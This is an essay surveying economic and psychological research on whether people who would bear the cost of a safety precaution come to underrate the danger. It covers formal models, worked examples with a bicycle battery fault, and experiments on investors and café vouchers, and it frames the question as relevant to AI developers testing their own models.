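# Motivated belief distortion when safety measures are costly: the evidence and its relevance to AI developers

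## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Motivated belief distortion is a shift in someone's beliefs caused by what they would like to be true rather than by the evidence. Psychologists and economists have studied it under several names, including motivated reasoning, wishful thinking and self-serving bias. One version concerns the mitigation cost of a precaution, which is whatever the decision-maker gives up by taking it, such as money, time, revenue or competitive position. The claim is that people who would bear this cost tend, because of it, to see the danger as smaller than the evidence suggests. This matters wherever the person who judges a risk would also bear the cost of reducing it. Companies that build advanced AI are in that position, since they test their own models for dangerous abilities and lose time and sales if the tests go badly.

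For example, a manager might be six weeks from launching an electric bicycle when an engineer tells her that a few battery packs ran hot in testing. Either the packs or the test rig may be faulty. Investigating and fixing the problem would delay the launch past the summer season. Over the next few days, the manager remembers that the supplier has a good record, that the rig has given false alarms before, and that nobody complained about last year's model. By Friday she thinks the packs are unlikely to be faulty. She has not lied, and everything she remembered is true. The claim is that she would have thought a fault more likely if investigating and fixing it had not meant delaying the launch.

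W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner in much the same position. The owner knows that his emigrant ship is old and has often needed repairs, and that an overhaul would be expensive. He overcomes his doubts by telling himself that the ship has come safely through many voyages. Those voyages are some evidence that it is safe, so the excuse is not absurd. Clifford could stipulate what went on in the owner's mind, which a researcher studying real people cannot do.

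### Estimate, threshold and decision

The manager's estimate is the probability she assigns to the fault. Her threshold is the highest probability at which she would still launch, and her decision is whether she launches. People often confuse these three, and some arithmetic helps to distinguish them.

Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *C* the cost of the delay, and *L* the cost of launching with a real fault, including injuries. Assume that the delay would certainly remove the fault. Launching then has an expected cost of *p* × *L* and delaying costs *C*, so launching has the lower expected cost when *p* is below *C*/*L*. If a faulty launch costs €10 million, this threshold is 10% when the delay costs €1 million and 20% when it costs €2 million. A manager who puts the probability of a fault at 15% would be right to delay in the first case and launch in the second.

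The cost of the delay should therefore affect the threshold, and so the decision, but not *p*, because the state of the batteries does not depend on when the selling season ends. Skipping a precaution can be the right decision, so a launch is not by itself evidence of a distorted belief. A manager might also set *L* too low by leaving out harm to her customers. That would be a serious failing, but her estimate of the probability of a fault could still be sound.

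Motivation may also affect how people put a probability into words. The psychologist Ziva Kunda suggested in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people may read a 60% chance as "slightly likely" or "somewhat likely", depending on which they prefer. She drew support from a 1966 experiment by Arrowood and Ross, in which participants expected to put more or less effort into preparing for a test they might have to take. The groups differed when they rated their own chance of taking the test on a six-point scale, but not when they estimated, as a percentage, the chance for people in their situation generally. A manager who calls a risk "low" may therefore have distorted the probability estimate itself or only the word used to describe it.

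### When reasoning counts as motivated

Kunda's article is still the usual source for the definition of motivated reasoning, which is that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach. She defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished the wish to be accurate, whatever the answer, from the wish to reach a particular answer, and people usually use the term for reasoning driven by the second.

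Kunda argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough material to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The bias lies in how they search for that material. They recall facts and rules that favour the conclusion, do not notice that their memory also holds material for the opposite one, and come away feeling impartial. The resulting shifts in belief can be modest. In one experiment she reviewed, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech were afterwards less opposed to it than a control group, but still opposed it.

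The manager therefore needs enough ambiguity in the evidence to reach the convenient conclusion and still feel fair-minded. If every pack had caught fire, there would be no ambiguity. In *Mindful Economics*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) agree that some ambiguity is necessary, but add that very little is often enough.

Showing that someone's reasoning fits this description is difficult. The psychologists Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, stress that a biased judgement is not enough, because the wish must have caused the bias. People very often already believe what they want to be true, and either the belief or the wish could make them resist unwelcome evidence. Kunda's own examples have this problem. In a 1965 study, the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking persuaded smokers less than non-smokers. The smokers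 may not have wanted to believe it, or they may already have thought smoking was fairly safe.

Kunda later tried to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably held similar prior beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article, showed no such difference. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. This is better evidence of a motive than the smoking study, though it still rests on the assumption that men and women started with the same beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a more recent approach, which is to measure wishes and prior beliefs separately. Celniker and Ditto did so in 2024 and found that each contributed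 to how people rated the quality of a study. Even then, either one may have caused the other.

In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan warned of a circular version of the argument, in which the only evidence for a motive is that the belief was useful to its holder. Bénabou and Tirole suggest some observable signs that might provide independent evidence of a motive. If a belief is motivated, people should err in the direction that benefits them, even when that means underrating themselves. Education and analytical skill should give little protection against the error. Challenges to the belief should provoke anger, whereas someone who was merely confused would welcome more information.

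The first of these signs comes closest to a test of cause. Researchers dispute the second. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found that people who thought more analytically ended up with political beliefs closer to an unbiased standard. A manager whose estimate is correct may also be angered by the suggestion that she reached it for convenience.

### The benchmark

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the earlier odds of a claim by how much more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A manager who puts the odds of the fault at 1 to 9 (10%) and then sees a test result three times as probable with a fault as without one should raise the odds to 3 to 9 (25%).

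Two people can follow this rule and still disagree. Given the same test result, a manager who started at 2% should end at about 6%, and an engineer who started at 20% should end at about 43%. Neither has distorted anything. The economist Michael Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, wrote motivated reasoning as a departure from the rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood × *M*^φ

Here *M* is larger for whatever the person would rather believe, and φ measures how much that preference affects their beliefs. When φ is zero, the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating.

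Hutmacher and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether this is the right standard. One view is that people whose opinions rest on good grounds may reasonably look harder for flaws in evidence that contradicts them. Another is that whether a result is welcome has no bearing on a study's quality and should not affect how people judge it. Checking only how people update can also miss problems with how they formed their prior. A manager who has spent years avoiding the complaints file could update correctly on Friday's test result and still be badly wrong.

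### Other explanations for a low estimate

Suppose the manager tells her board that the chance of a fault is 3%, while an outside engineer with no stake in the launch would put it at 15%. Motivated belief is one possible explanation for the gap, but there are at least four others.

She may be strategically misreporting, that is, stating a lower risk than she believes in order to influence the board. The problem is familiar from public works. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009), Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo discuss why planners' forecasts of costs, benefits and completion times are systematically too optimistic. The explanations they consider include deception and strategic manipulation as well as delusion, honest mistakes and bad luck.

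She may be optimistic without any motive, simply because successful launches come to mind more easily. She would then underrate both faults that are cheap to fix and faults that are expensive to fix. Kunda raised a similar possibility about experiments in which students were told they had a fictitious enzyme deficiency. These students rated the condition as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than students who had tested clear. They may have been protecting themselves, but students also generally expect to be healthier than average, which would give them a reason to doubt a bad result.

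Selection is another possible explanation. People who worry about faults may avoid jobs that require them to launch products, or may not last in them. Those who pay for safety would then be less worried than other people, even if nobody's beliefs had changed. The firm might still underrate its risks, but because of who it hires and keeps.

Finally, the manager may have better information. If she has seen the supplier's records and knows the rig's history, her 3% could be more accurate than the outsider's 15%. This possibility is easy to forget when the outsider's figure looks like a neutral standard.

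The explanations come apart over what she privately believes, and over what would happen to that belief if the fix became free.

| Explanation | Her private estimate | Her private estimate if the fix became free |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated belief distortion | About 3% | Rises |
| Strategic misreporting | About 15% | Stays the same, though her stated figure may rise |
| Optimism without a motive | About 3% | Stays the same |
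| Selection of unworried people | About 3% | Stays the same |
| Better information | About 3%, with good reason | Stays the same |

Several of these may be true of the same person. Waiting for the cost to change will not settle the matter, because costs often change for reasons that are themselves evidence about the risk. If the supplier offers free replacement packs, it has probably found a defect, and the manager ought to raise her estimate whatever her motives.

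### The ideal test

An experiment can avoid this problem. Several hundred managers receive the same file on the same battery packs, and a random draw determines whether each would lose a bonus by recommending a delay. Each manager then privately states the probability of a fault, and earns more the closer the answer is to what later testing showed. A probability stated under this kind of payment is called an incentivised belief. The experimenter has to ask for the probability because a record of who recommended a delay wouldn't show whether managers thought a fault was less likely or required a higher probability of a fault before recommending one. If the managers with a bonus at stake give lower probabilities on average, the bonus has changed their estimates.

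If two groups are given identical evidence, better information can't explain why their beliefs differ. But both groups must also pay attention to the same parts of the evidence, which is hard to arrange. In a series of bargaining experiments from the 1990s, participants who played the plaintiff in a lawsuit predicted a larger award from the judge than participants who played the defendant, though both had the same case materials. The economist Guy Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, pointed out that each side may have read most closely the arguments it would need in the bargaining, and then based its prediction on what it remembered best.

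The random draw controls for selection and for optimism that has no motive, because worriers and optimists should be about equally common in both groups. Payment for accuracy controls for strategic misreporting, provided that it outweighs whatever a participant could gain by misreporting. But payment could also hide a real bias, because a participant who stands to lose money if the packs are faulty might hedge by overstating the chance of a fault, so that the accuracy payment compensates for the loss. Payment may also make people think harder than they would at work, so a null result with payment does not show that unpaid judgements are free of bias.

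Mayraz's own experiment comes close to this design. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past prices, labelled as wheat prices, and asked them to predict a later price. "Farmers" earned more if the price turned out high, and "Bakers" earned more if it turned out low. He assigned sessions to the two roles at random and paid everyone a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted higher prices than Bakers, even though hedging would have led them to predict lower ones. The task involved no danger and no harm to anyone else, so it bears on the general mechanism more than on safety. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing beliefs about danger, because some of the patterns that participants had to identify could bring an electric shock.

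Mayraz's design lacks a neutral comparison group of people whose pay did not depend on the price. Without one, we cannot tell whether Farmers guessed too high, Bakers too low, or both. A neutral group would also show what ordinary mistakes look like on the same task. Thaler used neutral questions for this purpose in an experiment on political topics with about 1,000 Americans.

He also had to account for participants' existing opinions. He first asked each person for a figure that they thought was as likely to be above the true answer as below it. He then sent them a message saying that the truth was higher, or lower, from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and asked how likely the source was to be the one that was always right. Someone who follows Bayes' rule learns nothing about the source from such a message, because they think both sources were equally likely to send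 it. Participants nevertheless rated the source as 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the message suited their party than when it did not. Their ratings on neutral questions fell in between, which suggests that the motive both raised their trust in messages that suited their party and lowered their trust in messages that did not.

Researchers can seldom assign the stake at random when they study working professionals and firms, so selection and better information remain possible explanations unless the researchers account for them in another way.

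## How the cost of a precaution can change a belief

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions do not fit their beliefs. In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens used it to explain how people in dangerous jobs might turn down safety equipment that is worth its price. Yang writes in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance* (2025) that their paper introduced the idea to economics.

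### Workers who persuade themselves that a job is safe

Akerlof and Dickens's model has two periods. In the first, workers who know the true risk choose between a safe industry and a hazardous one that pays more. Those who take the hazardous job are afraid, and they can reduce the fear by coming to believe that an accident is less likely. In the second period, safety equipment becomes available. Workers decide whether to buy it based on what they now believe, and they decline if they think an accident is unlikely enough.

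For example, suppose the chance of an accident is 10%, an accident would cost a worker the equivalent of €100,000, and equipment that would certainly prevent it costs €6,000. A worker who knows the risk expects to lose €10,000 without the equipment, so he buys it. A worker who has come to believe the risk is 3% expects to lose only €3,000, so he doesn't buy it, which leaves him €4,000 worse off on average.

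In *Crime and Punishment Again*, Dickens (1986) applied the same approach to crime and spelled out two assumptions that matter here. One is that beliefs carry over from the first period to the second. If a worker could think the job safe on ordinary days and remember the true risk on the day the equipment became available, his belief would do him no harm. The other is that people foresee this carryover and its consequences when they make their first choice.

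A law that makes the equipment compulsory can then leave workers better off. Workers who foresee that they will decline the equipment will want extra pay for the accidents they will fail to prevent, and the law removes the need for it. They can also go on believing that the job is safe, because they will be protected whatever they believe. A worker would have agreed to the law when he took the job, though he may well resent it in the second period, when he thinks he is paying €6,000 for something worth €3,000. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market organisation, the argument is that legislation is needed to restore Pareto optimality, a state where no change could help one person without hurting another.

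This argument depends on the regulator knowing the risk better than the workers do by the second period. If the true risk were 3%, the law would waste €3,000 per worker. A binding agreement at the time of hiring could in principle have the same effect as a law.

Yang gives a more recent version in which quitting is the precaution. A worker at a chemical plant thinks a chemical he handles is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. Each period at the plant is worth 2 to him if the chemical is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, so on average −1. In the first period there is a recession and his alternative is worth −4, so he takes the job. In the second period the alternative improves to 0, so he ought to quit. But if his belief that the chemical is poisonous has meanwhile dropped below one third, staying looks better to him than quitting.

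In Yang's model, the worker's belief shifts so as to improve how his past decision looks, and a penalty limits how far it can move from where it started. With this penalty, which the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy had already used in a 2019 model of optimism, the result is

distorted belief ∝ original belief × *e*^(θ*v*)

Here *v* is the value of the past decision if a given state is the true one, and θ is the strength of the wish to feel better about it. If the worker ignores the second period when he judges his decision, a θ of 0.2 is enough to lower his belief that the chemical is poisonous from 50% to about 23% without any new information, and he stays.

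Evidence about real workers only partly supports this story. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which 24% of those in the industries with the fewest injuries considered their jobs dangerous, and the proportion rose with the industry's injury rate. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites an earlier finding that workers who thought their jobs were risky received higher pay for the risk. Workers are therefore at least somewhat aware of danger, but their estimates could rise with the true risk and still be too low.

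*How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reviews studies in which construction workers and railway shunters underestimated the risks of their routine tasks. The construction workers also overestimated the risks of tasks they rarely did, and the shunters overestimated the risks of tasks with a reputation for danger. Seabury and colleagues attribute this to availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. On this account, workers underestimate routine dangers because those dangers stop being memorable. Availability seems to explain these particular results better than a wish to feel safe, which does not easily explain why workers would overestimate some of the risks in their own jobs.

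### Fear and self-image

The workers in Akerlof and Dickens's model want to be less afraid. This is an anticipatory motive, a wish to feel less fear or more hope about the future. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) built a general theory on this motive in *Optimal Expectations*. They assume that people get some of their happiness now from what they expect later, so an optimist is happier while she waits. But she bases her decisions on the same beliefs, so she makes worse ones. For example, she saves too little because she expects to be rich next year.

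In the simplest case that Brunnermeier and Parker describe, a person consumes only in the second of two periods. Leaving out discounting, her well-being is then

*W* = ½ × (expected utility given her beliefs) + ½ × (expected utility given the true probabilities)

She chooses the actions that maximise the first part, because she takes her beliefs to be true, but her beliefs are those that maximise the whole. If optimism did not affect her actions, she would be as optimistic as possible. Because it does, her optimism is limited. She is still somewhat optimistic, because a slightly wrong belief leads to a decision nearly as good as the best one, while the gain in hope is proportional to the error.

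The self-image motive is the wish to see oneself as decent. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people learn what kind of person they are partly from their own behaviour, because they remember their actions better than the mixed motives behind them. Someone who skips a precaution has evidence that she is callous if she thinks the harm was serious and likely, but not if she thinks it was unlikely. She can therefore protect her view of herself either by taking the precaution or by lowering her estimate of the danger.

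Bénabou and Tirole's framework also covers the anticipatory motive, and Bénabou has extended it to groups. They add that people have a motive to believe what they are saying because it makes them more persuasive. This motive could matter to anyone who has to reassure a board or a regulator. In an experiment they cite, some participants learned in advance that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on a test. These participants became 50% more overconfident about their results.

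Fear and self-image lead to different predictions about who will distort their beliefs. Fear is a motive only for people who have something to lose from the danger itself. A manager who will never ride the bicycle, and whose income does not depend on how it performs, has little to fear from a faulty battery. She may still want to think of herself as someone who would not sell a dangerous product. A test rider with no say in the launch has reason to be afraid but no decision to justify.

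This suggests varying who makes the decision. If head office has already ruled out a delay, the manager did not choose to expose anyone to the risk, and the self-image motive should weaken. Yang cites experiments suggesting that dissonance can be stronger when people choose freely than when others choose for them. The anticipatory motive should not weaken, and could even grow, because a person who can do nothing about a danger loses nothing by being wrong about it. This motive should also be stronger when the outcome is far off, because there is more time to feel hopeful or afraid.

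Many real decisions involve both motives. A founder with most of her savings in the company has reason to hope its product is safe, both for her own sake and for her customers'.

### A worked illustration

The following illustrative model is simpler than the published ones and includes only the self-image motive. Suppose the bicycle manager's evidence supports a probability *p* of a fault. Let *A* be the moral weight she gives to the harm, in the same units as money, so that launching with a believed risk *q* puts a moral burden of *Aq* on her. The precaution costs *c* and removes the danger. Believing *q* instead of *p* carries a penalty of (*k*/2)(*p* − *q*)², which represents the effort of explaining away the evidence and the trouble that a wrong belief will cause her later.

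If she takes the precaution, she pays *c*. She has nothing to excuse, so she goes on believing *p*. If she skips it, her total burden is

*Aq* + (*k*/2)(*p* − *q*)²

Lowering *q* reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when *k*(*p* − *q*) = *A*, which gives

*q* = *p* − *A*/*k*

as long as *A*/*k* is no larger than *p*. Putting this value of *q* back into the total gives a burden of *Ap* − *A*²/(2*k*). She skips the precaution when it costs more than that:

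*c* > *Ap* − *A*²/(2*k*)

If she could not distort her belief, she would skip it only when *c* > *Ap*.

If *p* = 0.30, *A* = 10 and *k* = 100, lowering her belief by one percentage point brings her a relief of 0.1 and a loss of only 0.005. This fits Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, in which slight optimism causes almost no loss. Her net gain is largest when she lowers her belief by ten points, from 0.30 to 0.20, which brings a relief of 1 and a loss of 0.5. At twenty points the relief and the loss are both 2, so she gains nothing.

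If she can distort her belief, she skips the precaution when it costs more than 2.5, rather than 3. The distortion therefore changes her decision only when the cost is between 2.5 and 3. Whether or not she can distort her belief, she takes the precaution at a cost of 2 and skips it at a cost of 4.

The order of events can make this worse. Suppose her belief has already fallen to 0.20 when she learns what the precaution costs, just as Akerlof and Dickens's workers form their beliefs before the equipment is available. She now compares the cost with 10 × 0.20 = 2, so she would turn down a precaution costing 2.3, although she would have paid for it before her belief changed.

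Raising the cost *c* of a precaution lowers the average believed risk by making more people skip the precaution. It does not further distort the belief of someone who would have skipped it anyway, because *c* does not appear in the formula for *q*. For example, suppose 100 managers have the same evidence, but a delay is more costly for some than for others. Those who take the precaution believe the risk is 0.30, and those who skip it believe the risk is 0.20. If 20 managers skip it, the average belief is 0.28. If delays become more costly for everyone and 60 skip it, the average falls to 0.24.

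An experiment that compared only people who skipped the precaution would therefore find no effect of cost, even though cost distorted beliefs in the group as a whole. An experiment that raised the cost from 4 to 8 would also find no effect, because everybody would skip the precaution in both conditions.

Dickens's model of crime suggests that a very high cost might even reduce distortion. He starts from experiments in which adults told children not to play with an attractive toy. Weeks later, when the threat was gone, children who had faced a severe threat were more likely to play with the toy than children who had faced a mild one. The usual interpretation is that the mildly threatened children could not fully explain by the threat why they had left the toy alone, so they decided that they did not much want it.

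In the model, people feel dissonance only when their decision was fairly close. In Dickens's numerical example, increasing the penalty at first reduces the proportion of people who commit a crime when a good opportunity arises to 4%. Increasing it further brings the proportion back up to 35%, because people no longer need to tell themselves that crime is not worthwhile. Dickens does not apply this to precautions, but it would imply that a manager whose firm would go bankrupt if she delayed has enough of an excuse not to delay, and can admit that the batteries are probably dangerous.

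In the worked model, caring more about the harm makes the manager more careful, but it also gives her more reason to distort her estimate of the danger if she skips the precaution. If *A* is 20 instead of 10, she will pay up to 4 for the precaution. If it costs more than that and she skips it, her believed risk falls to 0.10. Someone who does not care about the harm at all (*A* = 0) skips every precaution and has no reason to distort his estimate.

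### Predictions

Ambiguous evidence should lead to more distortion. In the worked model, ambiguity lowers *k*, because one doubtful test result is easier to explain away than many clear ones. With *k* = 200, someone who skips the precaution puts the risk at 0.25, and people start skipping it at a cost of 2.75. With *k* = 50, the risk estimate falls to 0.10 and the cost to 2. In Yang's model, more information can provoke dissonance and leave a person worse off if its quality is low, while high-quality information reduces the uncertainty that made the dissonance possible.

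Distortion should also be smaller when errors do more harm to the believer (a higher *k*). Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start out too optimistic about a problem, then think harder about it if they have more to lose from being wrong. They cite psychological experiments in which participants were especially optimistic when neither the probabilities nor their reports affected what they earned. Akerlof (1989), in *The Economics Of Illusion*, argued that voters have almost no incentive to use information without bias, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result. Bénabou and Tirole add that a mistaken political opinion may still harm the person who holds it, for social reasons.

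The relevant harm is the harm a mistaken belief does to the person who holds it. A battery fire may harm customers severely, but if the manager has moved to another firm by then, her mistake harms her very little. Under the model, we therefore can't expect people to judge a danger accurately just because it is serious. A serious danger may even increase *A*, and with it the distortion.

For the same reason, asking whether people are more or less biased when the stakes are high is not very informative. Bénabou and Tirole predict that the more people have already sunk into an asset, the stronger their incentive to deny bad news about it. A larger bonus for launching and a larger personal fine for launching a faulty product both raise the stakes, but the bonus makes the precaution more costly, while the fine makes being wrong more expensive.

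### Whether people can choose what to believe

The main objection to all these models is that nobody can knowingly choose a belief. A manager can't simply decide to think that the risk is 20%, and if she knew she believed it only because it was convenient, she would stop believing it.

The economists who built the models accept that people do not consciously calculate what to believe, and their equations describe the beliefs people end up with. Dickens writes that cognitive dissonance is certainly an unconscious reaction, but argues that unconscious reactions can still take account of their consequences. Brunnermeier and Parker regard the process as subconscious and assume that people do not know their beliefs may be biased.

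Bénabou and Tirole say more about how she could come to believe this. She can influence how much attention she pays to a warning, how she interprets it and whether she remembers it. She may read bad news as good, recall it later as a mixed result, or forget it. She takes each of these steps before she forms the judgement she acts on, and she never has to believe something she knows to be false.

This does not fully answer the objection, because she might know that she tends to forget bad news. Suppose that tests produce a warning half of the time and that she forgets half of the warnings. If she knows this, whenever she can't recall a warning she should put the chance that there was one at one in three. That estimate is too low when there was a warning and too high when there was not. Over many cases these errors cancel out, since a person who corrects perfectly for her own habits has beliefs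 that are right on average. The average estimate of a danger can fall, as it does in the worked model, only if people at least partly fail to make this correction.

It may also seem implausible that an unconscious process could foresee the consequences of a belief as accurately as Akerlof and Dickens assume. Dickens considered what would happen if people instead reacted to dissonance automatically and without foresight. They might distort their beliefs in more situations, because they would no longer hold back when the distortion would do them more harm than good. The case for safety legislation would also change. Workers who did not foresee that they would later refuse the equipment would not ask for higher pay to make up for it, so a law would protect them from a mistake they had not been compensated for.

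## Experiments on incentives and perceived danger

The experiments closest to a costly safety decision mostly vary what people gain by taking a risk, rather than what they pay for a precaution. The two are often equivalent. Suppose the bicycle manager will receive a €5,000 bonus if she launches on time. Her firm could instead give her the €5,000 in advance and take it back if she delays. Under either arrangement she ends up with the €5,000 only if she launches on time, so the bonus is also a mitigation cost of €5,000. A larger bonus would raise that cost.

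The two can still affect her beliefs differently. Many people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so a deduction may distort her estimate more than a bonus. But taking money for exposing customers to danger may feel worse than failing to spend money on protecting them, which would give her more reason to play down the danger. Unusually high pay can also be evidence that a job is unpleasant or dangerous. A firm that pays for a precaution can usually still sell its product, whereas participants in most of these experiments can be careful only by giving up the risky activity.

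### Investors whose losses fall on someone else

*Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2023) describes an experiment with 286 participants in Berlin. In each round, an investor received €8 and saw a square of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, which was too short to count them. A risky investment would succeed if there were more red dots than blue. On a single screen, the investor then stated the chance of success and chose how much of the €8 to invest.

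A successful investment earned the investor 75% of the amount she had put in. If the investment failed, she lost the whole amount in the baseline condition. In the matched condition, she lost a quarter of it, and another participant, who had no say in the decision, lost the other three quarters.

An investor who cares only about her own average earnings should invest in the baseline condition if the chance of success is above 57%, and in the matched condition if it is above 25%. Between those two figures, investing in the matched condition makes money for her but loses money for the pair. Caution is also more expensive in the matched condition. At an even chance of success, an investor who keeps her €8 avoids an expected loss of €1 in the baseline condition, but gives up an expected gain of €2 in the matched one. The matched condition should therefore lower the chance of success she requires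 before investing, but it should not change her estimate of that chance.

Bosch-Rosa and colleagues randomly assigned participants to be investors or loss-takers, then paired them at random. Every investor went through both conditions, in an order that varied between sessions. Investors saw the same numbers of red dots in each condition, rearranged so that they would not recognise them. Because the same people saw equivalent evidence in both conditions, neither selection nor better information can explain a difference between the conditions.

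For the same number of red dots, investors put the chance of success about 4 percentage points higher in the matched condition than in the baseline condition. They also invested more, by about 13% of their €8. Another condition spread each loss over all the loss-takers in the session, which might have made investors feel less responsible. Estimates in that condition were 2 to 3 points above the baseline, and the difference from the matched condition was too small to distinguish from chance. Estimates in the two conditions combined were 3 to 4 points above the baseline.

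The stated chance of success hardly shifted when the evidence was clear. With 280 red dots out of 400, it averaged 89% in the baseline condition and 91% in the matched one. With 120 red dots, it averaged 10% in both. For the eight mixtures closer to an even split (185 to 215 red dots), it averaged 5 points higher in the matched condition. This fits the idea that people need some ambiguity to distort their beliefs, although an estimate of 89% also has little room to rise.

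The shift did not make investors too optimistic overall. Each investment had an even chance of succeeding before investors saw the dots, so accurate estimates should average about 50%. Investors averaged 45% in the baseline condition and 50% in the matched one, so the convenient estimates were closer to the truth on average. The experiment is still good evidence that the arrangement of losses changed what people believed.

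Bosch-Rosa and colleagues paid for accuracy only in their 2021 sessions, where a more accurate estimate gave the investor a better chance of winning €2 in each condition. The estimate and the investment they paid out came from different rounds, so investors could not use one to hedge against the other. The shift in these sessions was 4.5 points, so it does not depend on accuracy being unpaid.

### How much of the extra risk came from beliefs

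Investors in the matched condition had two reasons to invest more, because they stood to lose less and because they thought success was more likely. To separate the two effects, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues used the variation in the number of red dots to estimate how much beliefs affect investment. Each extra percentage point in the believed chance of success raised investment by about 1.1% of the €8. When others bore most of the loss, the believed chance rose by about 3.7 points, which would raise investment by about 4% of the €8 (3.7 × 1.1). The total rise was about 12%, so beliefs account for about a third of it.

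Their other versions of this calculation give shares between 31% and 34%. The abstract of the *Management Science* article, *Risk Taking Under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, gives the share as more than one third, at the upper end of that range.

The calculation assumes that optimism has the same effect on investment whether it comes from the dots or from a motive, and that the belief came before the investment. An investor might instead have decided to invest a lot and then named a chance of success to match. Her estimate would still be motivated, but it would be a result of the extra risk she took, not a cause of it. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between beliefs and investments remains ambiguous, and they suggest an experiment that varies the order of the two questions.

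### When nobody else could lose

The optimism could have come from the anticipatory motive or the self-image motive. To find out which, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues added a condition without a victim to the 2021 sessions. The 54 investors in those sessions again lost only a quarter of a failed investment, but this time nobody lost the rest. The investors' own possible gains and losses were the same as in the matched condition, so if hoping to win had made them optimistic, they should have been just as optimistic without a victim.

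Their estimates were only 0.6 points above the baseline, which is well within chance. They were about 4 points below the matched condition, even though caution was equally expensive there. The worked model predicts this for someone who has no harm to excuse.

The same condition helps show whether the larger investments or the higher estimates came first. These investors raised their investments by about 11% of the €8 compared with the baseline, but did not claim that success was more likely. People therefore do not automatically raise their estimates to match a larger bet.

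With only 54 investors, the margin of error still allows for an effect of almost 3 points from hope. The condition without a victim always came straight after the matched one, so some of the drop could be due to investors becoming generally more pessimistic as the session went on.

Investors took more risk when failure would hurt somebody else than when it would hurt nobody, by between 4% and 5% of the €8. Before each condition, they had also made some investments with a known chance of success, which left no room for interpretation. In that task they invested about 2% less when somebody else could lose, so they evidently cared about the other person. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues argue that when the evidence was ambiguous, the same concern made investors more optimistic, which led them to take more risk. The researchers had not expected this result and recommend repeating the experiment. In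 *When Social Preferences Backfire*, Bosch-Rosa and Heinemann conclude that financial regulation should include more precise and objective rules for estimating returns.

### A larger reward for a risky outing

In the Berlin experiment, the matched condition changed both the investor's incentives and whether anyone else could be hurt. *Motivated Risk Assessments* (Islam, 2021; working paper, last revised 2022) kept the possible victims the same and changed only the reward. The participants were 434 students in Lund, Sweden, in spring 2021. Swedish cafés had stayed open during the pandemic, and none of the students had been vaccinated against COVID-19 yet.

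Each student received a voucher for a café in the town, valid for two weeks and randomly assigned a value of 15 kronor (about $2) or 100 kronor (about $12). Staying away from the café cost students with the larger voucher 85 kronor more than the others, so this study comes closest of these to randomly varying the cost of mitigation.

The students rated how dangerous it was to visit a café, from 1 to 7, before they heard about the voucher and again 15 days later. Those who used their voucher also answered the question on their phones when they activated the voucher, just before their visit. They had no advance warning of this question.

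The larger voucher strongly affected behaviour. Of the 218 students who received it, 107 used it, compared with 19 of the 216 who received the smaller one. Some who used the larger voucher would have gone to another café anyway, but the proportion who reported visiting any café or restaurant was also 13 percentage points higher in the larger-voucher group.

Perceived danger moved in the opposite direction. Infections were increasing in the region, and students with the small voucher rated a café visit as 0.13 standard deviations more dangerous at the end than at the beginning. Students with the large voucher rated it as slightly less dangerous. The gap between these changes was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 40th percentile. About half of the gap arose because the large-voucher students did not become more worried as the small-voucher students did.

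This rating is not a probability, so a student could have lowered it just by becoming less willing to call the same chance of infection dangerous. Islam therefore also asked students for an incentivised estimate of the percentage of new infections that came from visits to cafés and restaurants. Over the two weeks, this estimate fell by 3.3 percentage points more among students with the large voucher.

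That result is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the 3.3 points comes from the groups' different starting estimates. Before they heard about the vouchers, the large-voucher students had by chance given estimates 1.8 points higher than the others. At the end, their estimates were 1.5 points lower than the others', a difference that is not statistically significant by itself. The payment was also small. Islam paid one randomly chosen student in each survey up to 500 kronor, an average of little more than one krona per student.

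### Whether the belief changed before the visit

Among the 126 students who used a voucher, the average rating had already fallen by 0.33 standard deviations when they activated it and hardly changed afterwards, which suggests that they didn't lower their ratings because of something they learned while sitting in the café. Islam considered whether they might have seen that the café was quiet, but the tables were upstairs, out of sight from the counter, and ratings fell by about the same amount before busy visits as before quiet ones. Students with the large voucher also didn't report searching for information about COVID-19 more than the others did.

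However, the evidence on timing comes only from students who went to the café, and some may have gone because they had already become less worried for unrelated reasons. Islam did not collect answers at a comparable time from students who stayed away, so the random draw cannot rule this out. The draw does support the conclusion that the larger voucher lowered the danger ratings, but it does not establish that each visitor first wanted to go and then played down the risk.

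The voucher was also valid for takeaway, which 51 of the 126 users chose. For someone who had decided to use the voucher, takeaway was a precaution that cost the same in both groups. The fall in perceived danger came mainly from students who ate inside and so had more to justify. This suggests motivated belief, but there is a similar problem here, because the students also chose where to eat, and those who had come to think the café was safe would have been more willing to eat inside.

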